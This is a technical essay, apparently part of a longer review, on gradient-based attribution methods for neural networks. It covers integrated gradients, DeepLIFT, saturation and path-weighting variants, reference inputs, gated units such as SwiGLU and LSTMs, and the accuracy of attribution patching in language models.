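The genomics simulation gives a better test because the researchers knew which parts of each sequence mattered. They planted up to three copies of motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. The sequences were split equally into those with both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1 and neither. The researchers trained one network to predict whether GATA1 was present, whether TAL1 was present, and whether both were. They used the background frequencies of the four DNA letters (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) at every position as the reference.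 In each test sequence, they took the five strongest matches to each motif and added up the attribution scores of the letters in each match.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both gave scores that rose gradually with the strength of the match, without the sudden jump of gradient times input. In the task that required both motifs, a strong TAL1 match should score above zero when the sequence contains both. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sometimes gave such a match a score of zero or less, but DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule never did. This failure is expected because the task resembles the minimum function, since neither motif is sufficient alone.

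However, applying RevealCancel at every unit gave noisy scores. The cleanest scores came from using the Rescale rule in the two convolutional layers, which detect short patterns, and RevealCancel in the layer that combines those patterns. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that when a pattern detector stays off, its input is often only noise, which the Rescale rule ignores. Users therefore have to choose a rule to suit each layer, which is harder when the layers' roles are less obvious.

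### Integrated gradients: an average along a path

Integrated gradients leaves the network's internal units alone. It moves the input in a straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because its scores add up to the integral of the output's rate of change along the path from $x'$ to $x$, which is the total change $F(x) - F(x')$.

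For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient with respect to each input is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that. Its average along the path is 0.5, so integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each input, as DeepLIFT does.

In practice a program adds up gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

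With too few steps, the scores add up to the wrong total. With five steps in the example, two of the five gradients are 1, so each input gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. With 25 steps, each gets 0.48. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the actual difference in output, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the two and add steps if they disagree.

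The language model predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more", and the gradients for all four words were close to zero. The average explains the prediction very differently. Sundararajan and colleagues report integrated gradients of 0.661 for "more", 0.189 for "claimed", −0.136 for "shareholders" and −0.181 for "the". These add up to 0.532, almost exactly the probability that the model gave "than".

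Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. A method could satisfy it by dividing that sum among the inputs at random, so Sundararajan and colleagues looked for further requirements to narrow the choice. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Sensitivity(b) requires an attribution of zero for any input on which the function does not depend. Linearity requires that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks equal the same weighted sum of their attributions.

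"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" cites a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing to state that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from the reference to the input, always satisfy these requirements together with completeness. The paper then proves that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry, meaning that two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal scores. Methods that average over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all the requirements. The requirements therefore allow both answers for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and don't determine which one describes the input's importance.

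### The first image tests

Sundararajan and colleagues tested integrated gradients in 2016 on 150 random ImageNet photographs with the Inception classifier. They ranked each image's pixels by score, blacked out the top 5,000 (10 per cent of the image) in 50 steps of 100, and tracked the average drop in the probability of the top class. Blacking out the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients caused a larger drop than blacking out those ranked highest by the gradient at the full image.

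The comparison changes two things at once, because integrated gradients averages the gradient and also multiplies it by the pixel's value, while the rival score was just the gradient's size. With a black reference, integrated gradients gives dark pixels low scores and seldom selects them, but the plain gradient can select many. Blacking out a dark pixel barely changes the image, so some of integrated gradients' advantage may come from the multiplication rather than the averaging. Sundararajan and colleagues also raise the concern that partly blackened images look unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall for that reason alone.

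They also measured how much of the attribution fell inside boxes people had drawn around the objects. They chose images whose boxes covered less than two thirds of the picture and whose classification depended on the boxed area. Integrated gradients placed a larger share inside the box on 82 of 100 images, with an average difference of 8.4 percentage points. A higher share is an imperfect sign of accuracy, because a classifier can properly use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

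### One function, two sets of DeepLIFT scores

DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also notes. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks as an example,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

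which have the same output for every input. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and at the reference (0, 0) it is 0. The Rescale rule and integrated gradients give these scores:

| Method | Network | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $f$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $g$ | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | $f$ and $g$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In $f$, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 0.5. In $g$, that value starts at 0 and ends at 1, so the Rescale rule uses a slope of 1. But along the straight path, the value in $g$ first dips below zero, because $x_2$ lowers it from the start and $x_1$ raises it only after passing 1. The outer ReLU is therefore off for half the path. The Rescale rule uses only the endpoints, so the dip doesn't affect its slope.

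Both sets of DeepLIFT scores add up to 1, and neither is clearly wrong as a description of the function. Setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2, which matches the score of −1 better than the score of −0.5. However, the scores depend on how the network computes its answer, which can vary between training runs. This dependence is a defect in an explanation of a model's behaviour, but someone studying the internal computation may want the scores to reflect it.

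DeepLIFT needs less computation than integrated gradients. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, equivalent to about four forward passes. Integrated gradients takes a forward and a backward pass at every step, equivalent to about 150 forward passes for 50 steps. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule usually approximates integrated gradients well, especially in simple models, but that the approximation fails in networks that multiply signals together. Integrated gradients is easier to apply to a new architecture because it needs only ordinary gradients and no special rule for each kind of unit.

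### The flat part of the path

Integrated gradients includes gradients from the flat part of the path as well as the steep part. To measure how much each part contributes, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path at the first point where the output had completed 90 per cent of its total change. They called the integral up to that point Left IG, the integral over the rest Right IG, and the procedure Split Integrated Gradients. By completeness, the Left IG scores sum to 90 per cent of the change in output and the Right IG scores sum to 10 per cent.

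They computed both parts for the logit of the correct class on 2,500 ImageNet images and three classifiers, with 200 steps. They compared the overall size of the parts using the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores.

| Classifier | Position of the 90% point | Norm of Right IG divided by norm of Left IG |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
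| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

The part of the path that produced a tenth of the change thus contributed larger scores than the part that produced the rest. Even after the output had completed 99 per cent of its change, the ratio was 1.57 for Inception-v3 and 1.05 for ResNet-50. The full map also resembled the map from the flat part more closely. For Inception-v3, its cosine similarity (where 1 means the same pattern) was 0.88 with Right IG and 0.63 with Left IG.

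This is possible because a curve is flat whenever the positive and negative contributions cancel. If every gradient on the flat part were exactly zero, as in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, that part would add nothing to any score. In these classifiers, the damage comes from gradients that remain substantial but nearly cancel in the sum. Sarpong and Commey instead attribute it to long stretches of near-zero gradients that obscure important features.

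Discarding the cancelling scores makes sense only if they are noise. Miglani and colleagues ranked pixels by each set of scores, then replaced the pixels with zeros, once starting from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. If a ranking is good, the output falls much faster when the top pixels are replaced first, so the area between the two output curves should be large.

| Classifier | Left IG | Full path | Right IG |
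|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

Dropping the flat part improved the result by 11 to 17 per cent. Adding small random noise to the image also changed Left IG less than it changed full-path IG (on VGG-19, the relative changes were 0.60 and 0.71). Right IG did much worse on both tests, but its area was well above the zero that an uninformative ranking would give. The flat part therefore contains some information about which pixels matter, but more noise than the steep part. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and gradient size along the path before trusting the total, and comparing the total with Left IG where the flat part dominates.

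*EAP-GP* (2025) reports that straight paths inside transformer language models also get stuck in saturated regions. Guided Integrated Gradients, another variant for images, bends the path to avoid such regions. According to Sarpong and Commey, it keeps completeness because it is still a path method, but it no longer guarantees equal scores for interchangeable inputs.

### Weighting the path by the change in output

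Cutting the path at 90 per cent treats everything before the cut as equally useful and everything after it as useless. In Integrated Decision Gradients, Walker and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each point by the rate at which the output is changing there:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

In integrated gradients, steep parts of the path count heavily and flat parts hardly at all. Evenly spaced steps can miss a short steep part, so the output is first measured at points along the path, and more gradient steps are placed where it changes most. For an image whose logit levels off after the first fifth of the path, 31 of the 50 steps fell within that fifth.

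They compared the method with integrated gradients and Left IG on 5,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers. Their insertion test restores pixels to a blurred image in order of attribution, highest first, and their deletion test blacks out pixels in the same order. Each test averages the class probability over its steps, so a good ranking gives a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

| Classifier | Test | Integrated gradients | Left IG | Integrated Decision Gradients |
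|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | Insertion | 0.498 | 0.535 | 0.592 |
| ResNet101 | Deletion | 0.181 | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| ResNeXt | Insertion | 0.276 | 0.299 | 0.324 |
| ResNeXt | Deletion | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.068 |

Integrated Decision Gradients came first in all twelve combinations of test and classifier. Left IG also beat ordinary integrated gradients in all twelve, which supports Miglani and colleagues' result with evidence from different networks.

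The weighting accounts for only part of the improvement that Walker and colleagues measured, though they credit it with solving the saturation problem. In a separate run on ResNet101, evenly spaced integrated gradients had an insertion score of 0.513. The weighting raised it to 0.546, and the adaptive placement of steps raised it further to 0.586. Adaptive placement does not change the integral being estimated, so a good part of the total gain came from estimating it more accurately with 50 steps.

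The weighting also has a cost that the tests cannot detect. Walker and colleagues claim that their method keeps completeness and linearity as long as the output never decreases along the path. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ meets that condition, yet going from 0 to 2 it gets a score of 2 for a change of 1. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path, and the weight there is 2. Doubling a network's output would also double both factors in the integral and quadruple the scores, which breaks linearity. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, show more generally that weighting the path by a function $g(\alpha)$ leaves the sum of the scores short of the true change by

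$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - g(\alpha)\big)\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

which is rarely zero unless $g$ is 1 wherever the output changes. Dividing every score by the same number can repair the total without affecting the ranking. Insertion and deletion tests use only the ranking, so they would give the same result either way.

A worse problem arises when inputs oppose each other. In the linear function $x_1 - x_2$, moving both inputs together from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0 throughout. Integrated gradients gives them scores of 1 and −1, which are their exact effects. Integrated Decision Gradients gives both a score of zero, because its weight is zero wherever the output is flat. A method that discounts flat parts of the path in this way will miss strong effects that cancel each other.

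### Work from 2026

Kamalov and colleagues propose almost the opposite weighting. Instead of one reference input, they average over many references spread evenly along the path, and they prove that this equals integrated gradients with weight $g(\alpha) = \alpha$. Gradients near the original reference count least and gradients near the actual input count most, so the flat end of a typical path gains influence. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ between 0 and 2, the available scores spread widely around the true change of 1:

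| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the input times the change | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 |
| Left IG, cut at 90% | 0.9 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 2 |
| Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients | 0.25 |

The argument for the new weighting is that it makes the scores more stable. If random noise disturbs the gradients equally along the path, the variance of the scores falls to a third, and simulations with three small functions confirm this figure. But the weighting also shrinks the scores themselves. For a linear function, the score falls by half while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58 per cent of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15 per cent relative to the score. This does not weaken the case for reducing the influence of the flat end of the path.

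*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports that, on 100 ImageNet images, the output along the path typically starts flat, then changes rapidly and finally levels off. Left IG removes only the final flat stretch. The paper's method divides the change in output at each step among the pixels, using positive weights that sum to 1 and increase with the squared gradient. A step with no change in output therefore adds nothing, and the attributions still sum to the overall change. However, the method has the same blind spot for $x_1 - x_2$, because the output does not change.

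Myana and colleagues tested the new method against ordinary integrated gradients and several variants on six networks, including three vision transformers, using three tests of how well the scores rank pixels. Ordinary integrated gradients came first in only one of the 18 comparisons. Either the new method or an earlier one that also shares out the change in output came first in the other 17, and the two differed little. This agrees with the earlier finding that flat stretches harm the ranking, although the researchers did not test Left IG or Integrated Decision Gradients.

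The same tables give a reason for caution about small differences between methods. Myana and colleagues and Walker and colleagues both tested Guided Integrated Gradients on a ResNet101 classifier by restoring pixels to a blurred image and tracking accuracy. Walker and colleagues report 0.626 for the guided method and 0.571 for ordinary integrated gradients. Myana and colleagues report 0.550 and 0.684, which reverses the order. The studies used different images, trained weights and numbers of steps, so both results may be right for their own settings, but neither ranking seems to carry over to the other setting.

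### The reference input decides what counts as a change

All these methods explain a difference from a reference input, so changing the reference can change the explanation. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the reference value and the rule for nonlinear units as DeepLIFT's only crucial settings.

The attributions from both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients depend on the reference. For the saturated network $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at (1, 1), both methods give each input 0.5 if the reference is (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0), they give both inputs zero, because the output is already 1 before $x_2$ changes. That is correct if the question is what $x_2$ adds when $x_1$ is present. However, neither method can recover the importance of a redundant input if the reference already contains its substitute.

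In integrated gradients, a pixel's score includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a black reference gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on it. If a classifier recognised a camera by its black body, the map would leave the body blank. A white reference would bring out the black body but give zero to any white pixels. The choice of reference also determines the path, and therefore which part of it is flat. Miglani and colleagues used a grey reference and Walker and colleagues a black one, so the lengths of their flat stretches are not directly comparable.

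Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with an output near zero, so that the scores explain almost the whole prediction. They also want the reference to contain no signal, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can score zero for "elephant", but using it as the reference would make the attributions partly explain the microscope and the disturbance. A black image and an image of random noise both qualify, and the requirements don't determine which to use. For text they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual word, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

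Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to choose the reference input based on what the user wants to compare against. Black is a natural reference for MNIST digits because it is their background. DNA has no blank letter, but they got sensible results either by using the background frequencies of the letters as the reference or by averaging the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence. Shuffling keeps the letters but breaks up the motifs, so the scores reflect the effect of letter order.

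DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT, also averages over references, as does expected gradients, which extends integrated gradients and draws its references from the training data. The scores then sum to the difference between the output and its average over the references. Averaging reduces the influence of any one reference, but the user still has to choose the set. In the saturated network, averaging over (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives each input 0.25, halfway between its scores for two different comparisons.

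## What goes wrong when one signal gates another?

An average slope works well for a unit that applies one function to one sum. Many networks also multiply two computed signals together. A gate is a signal that multiplies another signal, the content, and so decides how much of it passes. With gate $g$ and content $u$, the output is $y = gu$. By the product rule, the slope with respect to the content is $g$ and the slope with respect to the gate is $u$. If both change, the output changes by

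$$\Delta y = u\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta u + \Delta g\,\Delta u.$$

The first two terms are the first-order scores of the gate and the content. The third is an interaction term, which depends on both changes and appears in neither score. If the gate is closed ($g = 0$), the content has a gradient of zero whatever its value. If the content is also 0, the gate has a gradient of zero too. Raising both from 0 to 1 then raises the output from 0 to 1, but both scores are zero.

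Saturation is a different problem, because it makes the estimate wrong even when only one number changes. A product is linear in each factor when the other is fixed, so the estimate for changing one factor alone is exact. Opening the gate when there is no content has no effect, so its score of zero is correct. Measuring the exact effect of each factor separately would also miss the interaction term. Nanda notes that attribution patching in general captures each feature's individual effect and neglects interactions, but that activation patching has the same limitation unless the experimenter swaps all the relevant activations together.

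Interactions can still distort the estimate for a single component. An attention head adds its output to the residual stream, and a gated neuron in a later layer computes both its gate and its content from that stream. Swapping the head's output therefore changes both factors.

Real gates usually saturate as well. If a sigmoid produces the gate, $g = \sigma(z)$, the slope with respect to the gate's input $z$ is $u\,g(1-g)$. At $z = -6$ and $u = 1$, the slopes with respect to $z$ and the content $u$ are both about 0.0025, so almost no gradient reaches either input. Moving $z$ to 6 raises the output by 0.995, but the first-order estimate of that change is 0.030. At $z = 6$ the gate is open and the slope with respect to $u$ is close to 1, but the slope with respect to $z$ is still 0.0025.

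### GELU and SwiGLU

Some activation functions gate their own input. *DAVE* (2026), which presents a method for explaining vision transformers, writes GELU and the similar SiLU (also called Swish) as $f(x) = x\,\phi(x)$. The gate $\phi(x)$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function for GELU and the sigmoid $\sigma(x)$ for SiLU.

Suppose the input to a GELU moves from −3 to 2. The output rises by 1.96, from −0.004 to 1.954. The slope at −3 is −0.012, so the first-order estimate of the change is −0.06. The estimate has the wrong sign, as in the earlier step from −3 to 3, because GELU is still decreasing at −3. It reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near $x = -0.75$ and then rises.

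Knowing exactly how far the gate opens would not fix this. The gate rises from 0.001 to 0.977, and multiplying that change by the old content of −3 gives −2.93. The content's own term is 0.007. The total comes to 1.96 only after adding the interaction term, which is the gate's change of 0.976 times the content's change of 5, or 4.88.

Many recent language models use MLP layers in which the gate and the content come from separate weighted sums. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes one such layer, SwiGLU, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices, applies SiLU to one result, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. Each neuron computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ is now the gate's input. If $g$ moves from −6 to 3 and $u$ from 1 to 2, the output rises from −0.015 to 5.715.

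| Part of the change | First-order estimate | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Gate input alone | −0.111 | 2.873 |
| Content alone | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Interaction | none | 2.873 |
| Total | −0.126 | 5.730 |

Saturation of SiLU at −6 accounts for 2.98 of the 5.86 error, and the missing interaction term accounts for 2.87. Measuring the effects of the gate and the content exactly, but separately, would remove only the saturation error and would explain just half of the total change in the output.

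If the gate is open in the base run, the estimate errs in the other direction. The slope of SiLU at 3 is 1.088, and the first-order scores add up to −22.4, almost four times the true change of −5.73. The content's score is now −2.86 instead of −0.015, because lowering the content has a larger effect on the output when the gate is open. The output needs both the gate and its content, so the choice of base run changes the exact effects as well as the quality of the estimates.

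### DeepLIFT on a product

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule applies to functions of one input, so it does not cover a product. Ancona and colleagues found that if the ordinary gradient is left in place at the product, DeepLIFT loses completeness. Their example is

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

With (0, 0) as the reference input and (2, 2) as the actual input, the output rises from 0 to 2. The left-hand ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 0.5. The right-hand ReLU has an average slope of 1. At the actual input, the product's local slope is 2 with respect to the left factor and 1 with respect to the right.

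| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

DeepLIFT's total is twice the true change because the local slopes of a product credit the whole output to each factor. Averaging each factor over its two states would repair the sum, since

$$\Delta(gu) = \bar{u}\,\Delta g + \bar{g}\,\Delta u,$$

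where $\bar{g}$ and $\bar{u}$ are halfway between the starting and final values. This gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 1 each. Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness but divides the total differently, because $x_1$ has no effect until it passes 1. Both divisions split the interaction between the factors by convention, as any relevance rule for gated units must.

Ancona and colleagues report that DeepLIFT also diverges from integrated gradients and gives no meaningful results on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates, such as LSTMs. This finding applies to the rules they tested, which did not include one for products.

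### Gating without multiplication

One input can block another through a plain sum. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack as $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\,x_1 - x_2)$. Here $x_1$ stands for chest pain and $x_2$ for pain that gets worse with breathing, which suggests a cause other than the heart. If both are 1, the unit is off and both gradients are zero. If $x_2$ were 0 instead, the output would be 0.9.

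Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, also gives both inputs a score of zero here, because the sum entering the ReLU stays below zero as both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The scores satisfy completeness, since the output is 0 at both ends, but they don't show that $x_2$ cancelled the effect of $x_1$.

In the multilayer perceptrons that Dejl and colleagues tested, an average of 49 per cent of neurons were involved in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. This suggests that such blocking is common, but the figure does not measure how much it distorts the final attributions, because it counts neurons without weighting them by how much each conflict changes the network's output.

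### LSTMs with known answers

In a trained network, nobody knows the correct attribution in advance. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided the problem by setting the weights of small LSTMs by hand. An LSTM keeps a memory $c$ and, at every symbol it reads, computes

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,n_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f$ controls how much old memory is kept, the input gate $i$ controls how much new content $n$ is added, and the output gate $o$ controls how much the rest of the network receives. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and, like a sigmoid, flattens at both ends.

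One of Hao's networks checks whether a string contains at least one of four ordered pairs of letters, such as an *a* with a *b* somewhere after it. In the string *accb*, the *a* and the *b* determine the answer, and the two *c*s are irrelevant. The network keeps counters in its memory, and each count adds $\tanh(w)$, where $w$ is a weight that Hao can choose. Raising $w$ pushes the tanh further into its flat region but barely changes what the network computes. For example, raising $w$ from 4 to 8 changes the logit for the correct answer from 0.761 to 0.762.

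However, the gradient of $\tanh(wx)$ at $x = 1$ falls from 0.44 for $w = 0.7$ to 0.005 for $w = 4$ and 0.0000036 for $w = 8$. At $w = 8$, gradient times input gave every letter a score of zero. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $w = 64$, and Hao concludes that the method is much more resistant to saturation.

This is good evidence that saturation alone can erase a correct first-order score, but weaker evidence about gating, because $w$ saturates the content, while the sigmoid gates are saturated in every version of the network.

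Integrated gradients also had problems. Its heatmaps for $w = 8$, 16 and 64 looked different, although the counts in those three networks differ by less than 0.001. Numerical error may partly explain this. With a reference of zero and $w = 64$, the tanh rises almost entirely in the first few hundredths of the path, so a sum over 50 evenly spaced gradients would recover only 37 per cent of the rise.

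A harder case was a network that reads brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. It stores the open brackets in a stack and multiplies its signals by very large weights, so its tanh units are extremely saturated. Every gradient-based method, including integrated gradients, gave only zero attributions. Exact integrated gradients satisfy completeness, so they cannot all be zero if the output differs from its value at the reference. Every step of the numerical sum probably landed on a flat stretch of the tanh. If the stack had room for four brackets, the weight on an opening bracket would be 800, and the tanh would reach 0.999 within the first 0.5% of the path.

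Hao also tested how well the scores could guide deletions. In each of 100 random strings containing at least one of the four pairs, he removed the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair was left, with fewer deletions meaning better scores. He compared the counting network, with $w = 0.7$, with a second network that gives the same classifications but stores the current state of a step-by-step procedure instead of counts.

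| Method | Counting network: share of letters removed | State-based network: share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Removing one letter at a time (occlusion) | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network but was hardly better than chance on the other, so its resistance to saturation depended on how the network did the task. Hao's networks are extreme, since training rarely produces gates as saturated as $\sigma(50)$.

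Hao varied the gates in another experiment. The network adds to a counter for each *a*, subtracts for each *b*, and reports whether there are more *a*s. Hao applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output's score back through the network in proportion to what each unit contributed, and treated the gates as constants. With gates at $\sigma(4) = 0.982$, the network classified 90.1 per cent of 1,000 test strings correctly, and in 0.2 per cent of the strings LRP gave all-zero scores to an opening stretch with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s. With gates at $\sigma(8)$, accuracy was 100 per cent, and the share of strings with these all-zero scores was 42.1 per cent. That share was 99.8 per cent at $\sigma(12)$.

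If a gate is slightly below 1, old memory decays, so the *a*s and *b*s never cancel exactly. Fully open gates let the counter return to zero, and LRP passes no relevance back through content that is zero. LRP therefore assigned less relevance to the inputs of the network that counted more accurately.

### Before or after the activation function

An experimenter who patches a neuron can swap its value before or after the activation function. The exact effect is the same. If $z$ is the neuron's input in the base run and $z'$ its input in the source run, both swaps leave the later layers with $f(z')$. The first-order estimates differ:

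$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{before}} = M'\,f'(z)\,(z' - z), \qquad \hat{\Delta}_{\text{after}} = M'\,\big[f(z') - f(z)\big],$$

where $M'$ is the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. The estimate taken after the function uses the neuron's actual change, which the two forward passes already supply. This amounts to applying DeepLIFT's average slope at that one unit. For the GELU neuron that moves from −3 to 2, with $M' = 3$, the estimates are −0.18 before and 5.88 after. If everything downstream is linear, 5.88 is exact.

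For this reason, Kramár and colleagues measured neurons after the activation function. When effects are averaged over many prompt pairs, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons measured this way and for other activations that do not feed directly into a nonlinearity. For a single prompt pair, they recommend their corrected version of the method.

Measurements by Zhang and Wang fit this reasoning. They added a second-order term, computed with a Hessian-vector product, to account for how the gradient changes along the step. This cut the error by 56 to 67 per cent for neurons measured before the activation function, but by only 2 to 7 per cent for neurons measured after it. They attribute the small gain to near-linearity. But these reductions are relative, and a small one could also occur because the remaining error is not second-order.

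Measuring after the function corrects the neuron's own score but not the scores of the components that feed it, because the gradient still reaches them through the base-run slope $f'(z)$. In the SwiGLU example, suppose an attention head causes the whole change in both the gate and the content. The neuron's product, measured directly, gets the correct score of 5.73, but the head gets −0.13 for its effect through that neuron, so a researcher would find the neuron and miss the head.

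In a gated MLP, "after the activation function" is also ambiguous. Swapping the output of SiLU gives an estimate of 2.87, which is correct for the gate alone but omits the interaction. Swapping the product gives 5.73, which includes the interaction but doesn't show whether the gate or the content was responsible.

### Measurements on language models

Nanda guessed that attribution patching would do badly on circuits (sets of components that carry out a task together) in which a few MLP layers matter a lot, because those layers are more likely to be saturated. He thought circuits with many MLP layers might be fine if most of the layers were unsaturated and they did not build heavily on one another. He calls these ideas "wild speculations" with limited empirical support.

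Nanda's experiment only partly supports his guess. It tested GPT-2 Small, which has ungated GELU neurons, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the right name. The estimate was poor for the first MLP layer and good for the others. Nanda attributes the poor estimate to that layer's role as an extension of the word embeddings, which probably have a discrete structure, rather than to saturation.

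Zhang and Wang's results allow a rough comparison of models with and without gated MLPs. For the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, they divided the mean error of the first-order estimates by the range of exact effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

| Model | MLP type | Error on name task | Error on factual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | GELU | 22.3% | 68.7% |
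| Gemma-2-2B | gated | 16.5% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | gated | 14.8% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | gated | 19.8% | 53.2% |

The gated models do not have larger errors than Pythia. The task makes far more difference, in a direction consistent with Nanda's guess. Kramár and colleagues say earlier research links factual recall to early MLP layers and the name task mainly to attention heads. But the models also differ in size and training. Zhang and Wang also altered the prompts differently, swapping a name in one task and replacing a word with a random token in the other, and the random token may have changed the activations more.

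They also claim that the contrast between neurons measured before and after the activation function holds for gated models such as Qwen and Gemma. But the experiments they describe measure neurons before the function only in GELU models, so no direct comparison inside gated neurons supports the claim.

Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) studied individual neurons in models with gated MLPs. In Gemma-2-9B, they estimated the effects of all 14,336 neurons in a layer, then replaced the largest estimates with exact measurements until the total error fell to 1 per cent of the total effect.

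| Task | Exact measurements needed | Share of the layer's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to its subject | 32 | 0.2% |
| Choosing the right name | 2,416 | 17% |
| Completing a fact | 5,664 | 40% |

For verb agreement, the first-order estimates were almost good enough on their own, so gated neurons do not make attribution patching fail in general. For facts, the errors were spread over so many neurons that checking the largest estimates corrected them slowly. Within a single prompt, many neurons' errors also had the same sign. When Zhang and colleagues measured a small representative sample of neurons and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, the remaining error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. In the larger Qwen3 models (14 and 32 billion parameters), the reduction was 11 to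 24 per cent.

Thousands of separate gates, some opening and some closing, would not easily produce a shared sign, which suggests a cause common to many neurons. The experiment gives one score per neuron, so it cannot distinguish a saturated gate from a missing interaction term.

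## Why does attribution patching miss large changes in attention?

An attention weight is also a gate that scales a token's value vector. The softmax that produces the weight is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. A patch can therefore redirect a head from one token to another and change the model's answer, even though the gradient in the base run is close to zero.

Nanda predicted this failure when he proposed attribution patching. He listed five sources of nonlinearity in a transformer: the attention softmax, the neurons' activation functions, the multiplication of value vectors by attention weights, the normalisation in LayerNorm, and the final softmax. All five are usually close to linear over a small step. He expected the estimate to fail when a patch moves an important activation from a saturated region to an unsaturated one. He thought this was likely in circuits that depend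 on a few attention weights starting very close to 0 or 1, but expected the estimate to work for changes such as 0.3 to 0.7.

His own experiment did not show the problem. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, the estimates for queries, keys and attention weights were close to the exact effects. But the experiment covered only one task in a small model, and it doesn't establish whether the estimates stay accurate when a patch moves an attention weight most of the way from 0 to 1.

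### One key, one sigmoid

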